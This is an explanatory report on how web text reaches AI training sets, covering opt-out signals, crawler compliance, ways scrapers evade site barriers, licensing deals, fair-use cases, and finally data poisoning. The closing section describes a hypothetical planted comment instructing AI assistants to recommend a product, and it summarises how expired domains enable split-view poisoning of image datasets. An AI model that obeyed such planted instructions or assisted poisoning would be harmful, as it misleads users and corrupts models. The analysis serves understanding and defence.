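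The other adopted draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), specifies how to attach these preferences to pages. It adds a new kind of line to robots.txt and a matching header that a server can send with a page. "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" refuses training, and "Content-Usage: /ai-ok/ train-ai=y" permits it in one folder. The crawler first checks the Allow and Disallow lines to see whether it may fetch a page, then the Content-Usage lines to see what its operator may do with it.

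The new lines sit inside the ordinary groups, and a crawler follows only the group addressed to it. If the cook refuses training in the asterisk group but has a separate group for some other crawler, the refusal won't apply to that crawler unless the cook repeats it there. Kelley set out to spare owners this repetition, and did so by giving the refusal its own group. Kelley's format also has the advantage that many existing programs can already read it, whereas Google's current software, for example, discards lines it does not recognise.

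There is no equivalent token for search, although the vocabulary already contained a nearly agreed definition of it. Cooper finds the omission notable because Google and Microsoft together have almost the entire web search market and could have offered site owners a simple way to allow search but refuse training.

*AIPREF Content-Usage*, a page by the website-auditing company Lumar, reported in August 2026 that the working group's attachment draft had lapsed and that nobody had deployed it beyond its authors' demonstrations. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, still objects that the companies agreed on a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. Springer calls this "the antithesis" of how standards should emerge. Cooper expects that the token could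 become the normal method if enough owners add it, whatever the IETF decides.

### Copies, old crawls and intermediaries

All of these robots.txt signals apply to a path on a particular site, so they don't follow text that is copied elsewhere. If a food forum copies the bean post in full, the forum's robots.txt governs the copy, and if that file has no group for the token, a crawler will find no objection to training. Under Keller and Thomson's rule for conflicting preferences about the same work, any refusal overrides permission, but a developer can apply the rule only after recognising that the two pages are the same. A developer could carry a refusal from one copy to the others when its pipeline removes duplicates. If the pipeline simply keeps one copy, it may keep the forum's, which has no refusal attached.

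Illyes and Thomson mention two alternatives. An owner could embed the preference in the work itself so that each copy includes it, but plain text has no standard place for it. Alternatively, a public registry could list works and their owners' preferences, but this would require identifying the works and checking who was entitled to register them.

Under the attachment draft, each copy of a page is governed by the preference in force when the crawler fetched it. If the owner later refuses training, the refusal applies only after the crawler has fetched both the new robots.txt file and the page again. It does not cover older copies, such as the Common Crawl pages from 2013 that NVIDIA reused. A developer could choose to check a site's current preferences before training on an old copy, but this check is not part of the draft.

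When Common Crawl or a commercial scraper fetches a page, a different company may train on it. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, but the token does not restrict fetching. CCBot could store the bean post without breaking any rule, and whoever downloads the archive would then be responsible for looking up the cook's preference. They could find it in the robots.txt files that Common Crawl also collects and publishes. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents independent publishers, notes in Abu-Fadel's article that the four companies have not promised to avoid third-party scrapers or Common Crawl, and calls the token "window dressing". Kessler advises companies that buy web data to ask whether the seller reads the token and whether it can give the purpose of each fetch.

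The token should work reasonably well, once it is live, for an owner who wants search visitors but no training. It does not affect rankings in Google or Bing, and the owner can keep allowing OAI-SearchBot. The exception is an owner who gets many readers from the Gemini app, because Google still makes owners choose between being in both its training data and its grounded answers or being in neither.

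### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, gave the first detailed history of these refusals. The study covered 14,000 web domains that supplied three widely used training sets. In the year to spring 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5% of the tokens in Google's C4 corpus, and about 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for about 45% of C4, so much more of the corpus was restricted only in legal prose than in a form a crawler could read.

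AnswerIndex examined the 10,000 most popular domains on 19 and 25 November 2026. On the second date it could read the robots.txt files of 6,368. Of these sites, 17.8% refused CCBot, the most of any crawler, 16.8% refused GPTBot, and 6.7% refused OAI-SearchBot, the fewest. At least 10% therefore refused GPTBot, which OpenAI uses for training, but allowed OAI-SearchBot, which it uses for search. This is good evidence that some sites want to refuse only training.

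AnswerIndex originally reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot, or about 1,785 out of 7,083. That count included 715 sites that answered requests for robots.txt with error 401 or 403, which AnswerIndex had treated as blocking every crawler. Under RFC 9309, however, a crawler may proceed as if there were no restrictions when a request for the file produces an error in the 400s. Subtracting the 715 sites from both numbers leaves 1,070 out of 6,368, or 16.8%. The correction lowered OAI-SearchBot's figure by more, from 16.2% to 6.7%.

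The lower figures are correct as a count of robots.txt refusals, but they may understate how many site owners want to keep crawlers out. A server that withholds its robots.txt file from an unfamiliar research crawler may belong to an owner who doesn't want crawlers, but it may also still provide the file to GPTBot. Thunderbit, which sells scraping software, included 610 sites with no robots.txt file in its own census. These sites don't refuse any crawlers through robots.txt, so including them lowers every percentage.

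The results of *Consent in Crisis* and AnswerIndex don't form a trend because they weight sites differently. *Consent in Crisis*, the earlier study, weighted sites by how much text they contributed to a corpus, while AnswerIndex gives a newspaper with millions of articles the same weight as a bank with a login page.

### Which crawlers comply

A site owner can test whether crawlers obey robots.txt by disallowing a page and checking the server's log. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University did this with their own institution's websites. Over 40 days, they changed robots.txt in stages and tracked 130 crawlers that identified themselves. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, and some kinds of crawler, including those for AI search, rarely checked the file. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues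 found that most large companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt when it disallowed them, with ByteDance's Bytespider a clear exception. They also surveyed 203 professional artists, many of whom either had never heard of robots.txt or used hosting services that did not let them edit it.

TollBit's figures look worse for the AI companies. The share of AI requests to its customers' sites that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% by mid-2025. TollBit's business is charging crawlers, so it benefits if people think robots.txt has failed. The figures may also disagree partly because some counts include pages fetched at a user's request. Perplexity, for instance, holds that robots.txt generally need not apply to these fetches, so a count that includes them will find more violations than one limited to training crawlers.

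A widely repeated figure, that only 0.15% of requests from four AI companies were for robots.txt, doesn't show whether their crawlers obey the file. It comes from ScalePost, which measures how publishers appear in AI products. ScalePost tracked about a billion requests from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI over 30 days, across more than 50 publishers' properties. At that volume, 0.15% is 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 per property per day. A crawler needs the file only about once a day, so the low percentage doesn't show that crawlers rarely check it.

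Compliance with the October 2026 token will be much harder to check, even after the token goes live. If the cook refuses training and GPTBot then fetches the bean post, the log will show an ordinary visit whether or not OpenAI trains on the page. Only the developer's own records can show whether it did. Asking crawlers not to fetch the page at all is a blunter request, but the owner can see in the log when a crawler ignores it.

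### When a signal is binding

Keller and Thomson state that a preference does not itself create any right or prohibition. Whether an AI company has to comply depends on a contract or the law, and the European Union has gone furthest in giving machine-readable refusals legal force. (American disputes mostly turn on whether training is fair use under copyright law, a question the courts have not settled.)

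Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For works publicly available online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 separately allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works for text and data mining in scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of this. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and complying with Article 4 reservations.

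Courts are still deciding which opt-outs count as machine-readable. A German photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit that built a large dataset of image links and captions, over a picture on a site whose terms banned automated downloading in plain English. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg rejected the claim, partly because it was not convinced that software in 2021 could have recognised such a sentence as a reservation of rights. A robots.txt rule avoids this problem, though the person who controls the file is often not the rightsholder. The reader who commented on the bean post probably owns the copyright in the comment, but only the cook can edit robots.txt.

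The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include most of the largest American and European model developers. They commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, and to honouring other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that are technically sound and widely used by rightsholders. Google describes the October token as consistent with the Code, but it is less clear that the Code requires anyone to obey it. A crawler that strictly follows RFC 9309 would ignore rules addressed to a name it doesn't recognise. The token would have to qualify as one of the other protocols, which would require either the IETF's approval or wide use by sites.

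Meta declined to sign the Code and has not committed to the token, though the AI Act and the copyright directive still apply to it in Europe. Meta is one of the busiest AI crawlers by several counts, so an owner who relies on the token alone will miss a large part of the traffic.

### Stronger signals or open access

Publishers want more than the companies have offered. Springer objects that the draft allows training unless a site owner opts out, which puts the work on millions of owners instead of a few developers. Others complain that it doesn't cover AI answers, which are now important in licensing negotiations. Bannister is scornful of it but would still use it as one of about 1,000 tools. Publishers argue for stronger signals because an owner has to ask in advance, cannot check the result, and has no say over copies that have already left the site.

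The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, worries that stronger refusals would also stop search engines, archives, journalists and researchers, who all depend on fetching public pages automatically, usually without asking. In *Blocking the Internet Archive Won't Stop AI, But It Will Erase the Web's Historical Record* (2026), it criticised newspapers that had shut out the web's main historical archive to keep their articles from AI companies. Its *AI and Copyright* (2025) argues that if developers needed permission for every work, only the richest companies could afford to train models.

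The EFF's objection about archives applies mainly when sites refuse to let crawlers fetch their pages. Common Crawl's CCBot is the most refused crawler in AnswerIndex's census, even though Common Crawl trains no chatbots and researchers use its archive for many other purposes. If site owners trusted a signal that refused only training, they could let CCBot back in. They have little reason to trust one yet, because nobody has promised to check for the opt-out token before training on Common Crawl's copy of a page.

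The argument about competition is harder to answer with a better signal, because publishers who opt out today shut out new AI companies, while those that crawled earlier keep their copies. Publishers can fairly reply that they never agreed to give up their work to support competition among AI companies.

Keller and Thomson try to protect some open access by accepting that people may override a preference for reasons such as research, preservation or accessibility. A library that ignores a refusal in order to keep a historical copy, or a charity that makes captions for deaf readers, would have a good claim to this exception. An AI company with a research department might claim it too, and the draft appoints nobody to decide which claims are valid.

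## Blocking, evasion and paid access

An access control is a technical barrier that stops a visitor from getting a page. Unlike an opt-out signal, it is meant to work even on crawler operators who don't want to comply. If the cook's server refuses a request for the bean post, the crawler gets an error message instead of the page.

Unlike a robots.txt file, a barrier sometimes blocks human readers by mistake, because the server has only a fraction of a second to determine whether a visitor is a person. Site owners accept this because crawlers cost them money, and because an AI company has little reason to pay for pages it can take freely.

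### How sites keep crawlers out

A request to a web server normally includes a line, called the user agent, that names the software that sent it. The simplest way to block a crawler is to refuse requests whose user agent contains its name, such as GPTBot. This doesn't affect other visitors, but the sender can write anything in that line, so the filter stops only crawlers that give their real names.

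A site can also filter by IP address. OpenAI, Google and some other companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a server can detect a crawler that falsely identifies itself as GPTBot. Some site owners block all requests from cloud-computing companies because few human readers connect from their servers. This can also block people whose VPNs route traffic through data centres, as well as small search engines and university researchers, who often rent cloud servers.

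A rate limit caps how many pages one IP address may fetch in a given time. Suppose a food forum with 600,000 pages allows 60 a minute. Ordinary readers would not notice the limit, but a crawler with one address would need about a week to copy the forum. A crawler with 10,000 addresses could fetch 60 pages from each and finish in a minute without breaking the limit. The limit is most likely to block the wrong people when many of them share an address, as in a school or on some mobile networks.

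Computational puzzles make the visitor's browser do some work before the server sends the page. Anubis, a free tool that the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, became popular with open-source projects that AI crawlers were overloading. The server sends a string of characters, and the browser looks for a number to append to it so that the hash of the result begins with a set number of zeros. A hash function scrambles any input into a fixed-length code, so the browser can find the number only by guessing. Each digit of the code has 16 possible values, so four leading zeros take 16⁴ = 65,536 guesses on average, which is quick on an ordinary computer.

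Anubis's puzzles are meant to cause a delay too short to annoy one reader but expensive for a crawler that wants millions of pages. The expense is likely to be small, though. At a million guesses a second, one processor core would solve a million puzzles in about 18 hours, and renting a core for that long costs very little. Anubis also remembers visitors who have solved a puzzle, so a crawler need not solve one for every page. The puzzles seem to work mainly because many crawlers don't run the scripts on a page, which an operator who wants the text badly enough can fix. They also block readers who have turned scripts off.

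A login is a stronger barrier because the site can tie each request to an account, limit what the account downloads and close it if necessary. The account holder has also agreed to terms that a court may enforce. But search engines generally cannot index pages behind a login, and casual readers tend to leave when asked to log in, so a site that depends on search visitors, such as a recipe blog, could hardly stay in business if it required one.

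Cryptographic signatures help a site recognise the crawlers it wants to admit. Under Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare has promoted since 2025, a crawler's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The crawler signs its requests with the secret key, and the server checks the signature against the published one. A scraper without OpenAI's secret key could not pass as an OpenAI crawler. The signature identifies the sender but doesn't show how it will use the page, and the scheme doesn't detect scrapers that send unsigned requests and pose as people.

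Many popular sites seem to use none of these barriers on their home pages. In June 2026 DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten test bots to the home pages of 21,491 heavily visited sites. All ten got into 65.3% of the sites, and only 2.4% of the sites blocked all ten (Rijo, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, 2026). Sites have less reason to guard their home pages than their other pages, so the result may understate how well they protect their articles.

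### How scrapers get in

The easiest way past a filter is to disguise the crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of doing this. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and told all crawlers to stay out. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers included details of their contents. Cloudflare attributed the visits to software posing as the Chrome browser on a Mac, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Perplexity could hardly have learned about the new sites elsewhere, so the test was sensibly designed, but it concerned retrieval and does not show that anyone trained on the pages.

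A website can still identify a scraper with a false name by its IP address, so many scrapers rent addresses that look less suspicious. A residential proxy relays requests through a household's internet connection. The scraper sends its request to a proxy company, which passes it to a device in somebody's home, perhaps a television box. The device fetches the page and sends it back the same way. In the website's log, the request appears to come from someone at home. If the site blocks that address, it may also block the household, and the scraper can send its next request through a different home.

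Some people knowingly rent out their internet connections for a little money. Others have installed a free app whose developer was paid to include proxy software, and may have missed the sentence about it in the terms. Still others have their connections used without their consent. In June 2025 the FBI warned the public about BADBOX 2.0, a network of millions of infected devices, including TV streaming boxes, projectors and digital picture frames. Criminals had put malicious software on some of the devices before sale and infected others through apps during set-up. They then sold or gave away access to the owners' home networks.

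In January 2026, Google moved to disrupt IPIDEA, which it called one of the world's largest residential proxy networks. The operators offered app developers money to include the network's code in their apps. In one week that month, Google saw more than 550 of the hacking groups it tracks using IPIDEA's addresses, some for crime and some for espionage.

Scrapers who rent residential proxies may therefore be helping to pay for networks that criminals also use. Websites may block the address of a household whose connection is used this way, or investigators may trace somebody else's crime to it. Neither warning connects a particular AI company's training data to an infected device. Such a connection would be hard to establish, since a proxy company mixes its customers' traffic and the customers rarely learn whose internet connection they are using.

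An AI company can also pay someone else to do the scraping. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) describes SerpApi, a company of about 42 people that sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results to customers including Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity. Search results contain excerpts from other people's pages, so some of a site's text can reach an AI company even if the site blocks every crawler except Google's. Reddit claims that Perplexity obtained Reddit content this way. According to its October 2025 complaint, Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and Perplexity was repeating the contents within hours.

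Search companies may also sell material from their own crawls. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave, which makes a web browser and search engine, of selling scraped news to AI companies for training, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*.

### The subscription articles in Common Crawl

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, identifies itself to the websites it visits. Yet in November 2025 Alex Reisner of The Atlantic estimated that Common Crawl's archive held millions of articles that publishers normally sell by subscription, including articles from The Economist, the Los Angeles Times and The Atlantic itself.

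Many news sites send every visitor the full text of an article, along with a script that runs in the browser and hides the text if the visitor has no subscription. CCBot saves what the server sends without running the script, so it gets the whole article.

Such a page is public in the technical sense, though whether it should count as public is debatable. *A Profile of Common Crawl*, a commentary on the investigation, points out that publishers build pages this way partly so that search engines can read the full text, and that they could use a harder paywall. The server could check for a subscription before sending the article. Instead, it sends the article to every visitor, and the script hides the text from non-subscribers only if their browser runs it. This makes the script closer to an opt-out signal than to an access control.

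That does not give anyone permission to copy it. The cook still owns the copyright to the bean post, even though anyone can read it. Common Crawl could also have recognised many of these articles as paid. Google asks publishers who hide text this way to label it in the page's code with a property called isAccessibleForFree, and a crawler could look for that label and skip the page. When Reisner asked about publishers who wanted to be left out, Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, said they shouldn't have put their content on the internet.

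Common Crawl's handling of removal requests is harder to defend. The New York Times asked it in July 2023 to remove earlier copies of its articles, and said that November that Common Crawl had complied. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, that about 50% of its members' content had been removed. Other publishers were told 50%, then 70%, then 80%. But Reisner found many of these articles still in the archive, and the file records showed no changes to content files since 2016, according to PPC Land. Skrenta did not explain where the percentages came from.

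The search tool on Common Crawl's website showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. Reisner found similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied that Common Crawl had lied to publishers or gone behind paywalls. He wrote that CCBot does not log in to sites or use methods designed to evade restrictions. Because Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files without breaking their integrity, he explained, it handles removals by leaving a publisher's pages out of later crawls and making the old ones inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. He added that a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl generates its indexes and is not meant to deceive.

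This answer is fair on paywalls but weak on removal. A developer building a training set can download the archive files in bulk without consulting the index, so hiding an article from the index leaves it available for training. Publishers who check the index to see whether their articles are gone are the most likely to be misled. Common Crawl could in principle publish replacement files without the articles, but this would take considerable work and would not remove copies that others had already downloaded or built into corpora such as C4.

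Publishers have since become more aggressive. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, urged Common Crawl to honour removal requests, and 20 publishers including CNN and NBC opted out. Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) reports that another group, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June. The group's lawyers are examining whether Common Crawl's assurances amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. The group also argues in the letter that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

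Common Crawl publishes a registry of sites that have opted out, and the News/Media Alliance's entry alone covers more than 900 news websites. Developers could use this registry to remove those sites' articles from old crawls before training, but nothing in the archive forces them to.

### Selling access

Website owners who can block crawlers can also charge them for access. Cloudflare launched a pay-per-crawl service in July 2025 that lets owners choose whether to admit each crawler free, charge it or block it. If the owner charges, the server answers the crawler's request with a price and the code 402, "Payment Required", which had been in the web's standards since the 1990s but was hardly used. The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money. The system needs to identify crawlers cryptographically, because otherwise one company could run up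 a bill in another's name.

A site's owner sets one price for the whole domain, so a two-line notice costs as much to fetch as a year-long investigation. At half a cent a page, a blog with 3,000 paid fetches a month would earn $15. A cooking blog would probably earn less, because an AI company that didn't want to pay could find plenty of other pages on the same subject.

Machine-readable licences let an owner state more detailed terms. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed in September 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that points to a licence file. In that file, the owner can allow training in return for credit, or charge a fee per crawl or per AI answer that uses the page. Crawlers can still ignore the licence, as they can an opt-out signal. RSL's backers also set up a collective to negotiate for many owners at once, as music royalty societies do, which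 could help owners too small to bargain alone.

Some publishers are trying to make their terms binding by contract. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a plan to add terms that permit crawling only for search, bill AI companies that scrape anyway, and sue those that don't pay. The publishers would have to persuade a court that a company had agreed to the terms just by crawling their articles.

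Most of the known money has come from direct deals between large companies. They rarely publish the terms, so these figures come from press reports:

| Buyer | Seller | Year | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reddit | 2024 | about $60 million a year |
| OpenAI | News Corp | 2024 | more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services |
| Microsoft | HarperCollins | 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, split with the author |
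| Amazon | The New York Times | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

These prices cover more than training text. Amazon's deal, for example, also lets it show summaries and excerpts of Times articles. The sellers are companies with huge archives, well-known names and lawyers. No AI company will negotiate separately with a million food bloggers, and a platform that gets a deal may not share the money with its users. Google's payments go to Reddit rather than to the people who wrote the posts.

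### Whether training is fair use

How much an owner can charge depends partly on the law. If developers need permission to train on open pages, the owner can ask for payment for them; otherwise, it has little to sell except access to pages behind a barrier. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had not settled this question as of 5 November 2026.

Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was taken and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, meaning one with a new purpose or character, is more likely to be fair.

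In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions depended on the evidence before the judge, so neither gives general permission to train.

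Both judges refused to count lost training fees as harm to the market. Chhabria considered the argument circular, since owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one. Copyright Alliance (2026), a group representing copyright owners, argues instead that robust markets for training licences already exist and that courts should count damage to them. Its brief is part of the combined suits against OpenAI in New York, where the parties are asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. If the judge agrees with the brief, the deals in the table become evidence against the AI companies that signed them, and may make it harder for those companies to argue that they don't have to pay for text.

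Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. The money was for how Anthropic had obtained the books and did not include a licence for future training. The sum gives other developers a good reason to care where their text comes from.

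The settlement would not have helped the cook, because it covered only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Registration lets an owner claim statutory damages, which run from $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Without it, an owner has to prove an actual loss, which might be a few cents for one bean post. Large publishers register their work routinely, but most bloggers have never thought of it.

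The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence built an AI search engine for lawyers that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos containing legal questions, many of them drawn from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that 2,243 of these headnotes were protected by copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use.

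ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which it had used only for training. The court instead considered the purpose of the training, and found that Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, notes that ROSS could have written its questions from roughly ten million free court opinions. It used the headnotes because they were convenient, and the court responded, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

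Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) treats the ruling as a bad sign for generative AI defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to protect the headnotes at all, because there are only so many ways to state a point of law. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. The Third Circuit's decisions also don't bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing the largest suits against chatbot makers.

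The maker of a general chatbot can more easily claim a new purpose for the text it learned from, because the chatbot does so many things. The bean post is a tiny part of the training text for a system that also writes code and translates letters. A product that answers questions about today's news, built on articles from the newspapers it is meant to replace, looks much more like ROSS.

Two footnotes in the opinion could matter to scrapers. ROSS had tried to get into Westlaw with another firm's credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and the court held that the attempt counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. ROSS also did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying. An AI company that buys text from a middleman could likewise share liability for how the text was copied.

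### Suits over getting past a barrier

Owners have also sued over the evasion itself. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Film studios wanted the law to stop people from breaking DVD encryption. It appeals to website owners because a scraper might violate it even if a court found the training to be fair use.

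Google sued SerpApi under this law in December 2025, accusing it of defeating SearchGuard, a system that keeps automated visitors out of Google's search results. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims on 20 July 2026. Section 1201 requires the measure to work with the copyright owner's authority, and Google had not plausibly alleged that the owners of the material in its results had given it that authority, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Southern's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* (2026) explains that blocking scrapers from public search results is not enough by itself to support such a claim.

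Google filed an amended complaint in August that relied on its content licences. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge also dismissed this complaint on 9 November and gave Google 21 days to file another. Google's position is awkward because it has to emphasise that its results contain other people's copyrighted work, which it collected by crawling. After the first dismissal, Stan (2026) warned in *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi* that refiling could draw attention to Google's own scraping.

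Reddit's suit over the test post uses the same law against SerpApi, Perplexity and others, and has a similar weakness. Techdirt objects that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit. A newspaper that guards its own articles should have a stronger case, since it usually owns the copyright and can authorise the barrier itself. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers included circumvention claims in an October 2026 suit against Anthropic, which may become a better test. Even a newspaper's claim might fail if the barrier is only a script that hides the article, because a crawler that never runs the script has arguably not bypassed anything.

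Other laws give owners less help with open pages. In 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a federal appeals court found that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the main American anti-hacking law. That finding did not extend to pages behind a login. A site can also sue for breach of contract without owning the copyright. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 partly for breaking its user agreement, which forbids commercial use without written consent. But in 2024 a California judge dismissed claims by the social network X against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because copyright law overrides contract terms that simply forbid copying. A site that doesn't own its users' posts may therefore find it hard to use a contract to stop others from copying them.

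For now, requiring a login gives a site owner a stronger legal position than filtering traffic to open pages, but it also turns away the most readers of any barrier.

### Who else is shut out

The EFF's worry about archives and researchers applies to barriers as well as opt-out signals. By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive's access to their stories, according to a Nieman Lab count reported by Techdirt. Tori Noble of the EFF, writing in Techdirt, warns that price-comparison tools are also at risk, but accepts that AI bots can knock a site offline.

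Simple barriers also affect well-behaved crawlers the most. The Internet Archive's crawler identifies itself, so a site can block it with one line in its server settings, while a scraper that uses residential proxies may get through. A newspaper can easily be left out of the historical record without keeping its articles from the scrapers it wanted to stop.

Publishers reasonably reply that an AI company they have refused might take the same articles from an archive, so they cannot protect their work without blocking the archive too. Common Crawl's trouble with removing content supports this concern. Archives could address much of it by limiting bulk downloads while still letting people look up individual pages. Cryptographic identification would let a newspaper admit such an archive's crawler without also admitting scrapers that impersonate it.

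If sites admit only crawlers they recognise, a new search engine would have to get onto the list of approved crawlers before it could build an index. For many sites, Cloudflare will keep that list. Paid access also favours the richest companies, an argument the EFF has made about requiring permission. Publishers can answer that a company spending billions on chips can afford to pay for text, but no university laboratory can afford $60 million a year for Reddit's data.

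Owners could charge large companies and let small or nonprofit ones in free. Cloudflare's service already allows this, with a separate setting for each crawler. The cook could charge GPTBot and admit CCBot for free, but then any company, including those the cook meant to charge, could download the bean post from Common Crawl.

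## How planted text gets into a training set

Data poisoning means deliberately placing content in training data to change how the trained model behaves. It worries security researchers because almost anyone can try it by posting a comment, editing a page or buying a cheap domain name. But the planted text reaches the training set only if it gets through the curation pipeline, which discards most of what a crawler collects.

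### What counts as poisoning

Suppose someone comments under the bean post, "In the mountains, only a Beanmaster pressure cooker gets beans soft." (The brand is invented, and any pressure cooker should work.) Whether the comment is poisoning depends mainly on why they posted it.

If the writer owns a Beanmaster, likes it and wrongly assumes that other brands would fail, the comment is an honest error. A model might learn the error, but nobody intended that. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies also separate malicious changes to data from accidental errors, but warn that both can harm a model.

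Beanmaster's marketers could have posted the comment for any or all of three reasons. If they wanted to persuade the cook's readers, it is propaganda aimed at people, in this case disguised advertising. If they added a link so that Google would rank their shop higher, it is search-engine manipulation. If they hoped that crawlers would collect it and that future chatbots would recommend the pot, it is data poisoning.

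Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads while it is working. If the comment said that AI assistants summarising the page must recommend Beanmaster, a chatbot that retrieved the page might follow that instruction. The model would not change, so the attack would stop once the cook deleted the comment and the chatbot fetched a fresh copy of the page. A poisoned model, by contrast, keeps what it learned until the developer retrains or replaces it. The OECD, summarising a taxonomy of attacks by the American standards institute NIST, lists poisoning and prompt injection separately.

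A chatbot could also retrieve the original comment and be misled by it, but because the comment contains no instructions, the chatbot would only be relying on a bad source.

A developer who finds the comment in a training set usually cannot tell whether a happy customer or a marketer wrote it. The wording may be the same either way, and so may its effect on the model. The motive matters more for estimating the danger, because a customer posts once and a marketer may post thousands of times.

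### Addresses that change hands

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways an outsider with little money could do so.

One attack affects datasets that contain web addresses instead of content. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions. Storing and sharing the images themselves would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems, so each developer downloads them from the original sites, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired. Anyone who buys an expired name can put a different picture at the old address, and the next developer will download it and pair it with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning,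 because the dataset's builders and its users see different things at the same address.

To find out how common expired domains were, researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They ranked the domains for sale by how many images each dollar would buy. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or a similar dataset, COYO-700M (about 75,000).

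In one training test, 1,000 planted images were enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. But an attacker cannot change the captions, so they need expired domains whose existing captions suit the attack.

New datasets have the problem too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, because the builders had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses. Buying all of those domains would have cost less than $1,000.

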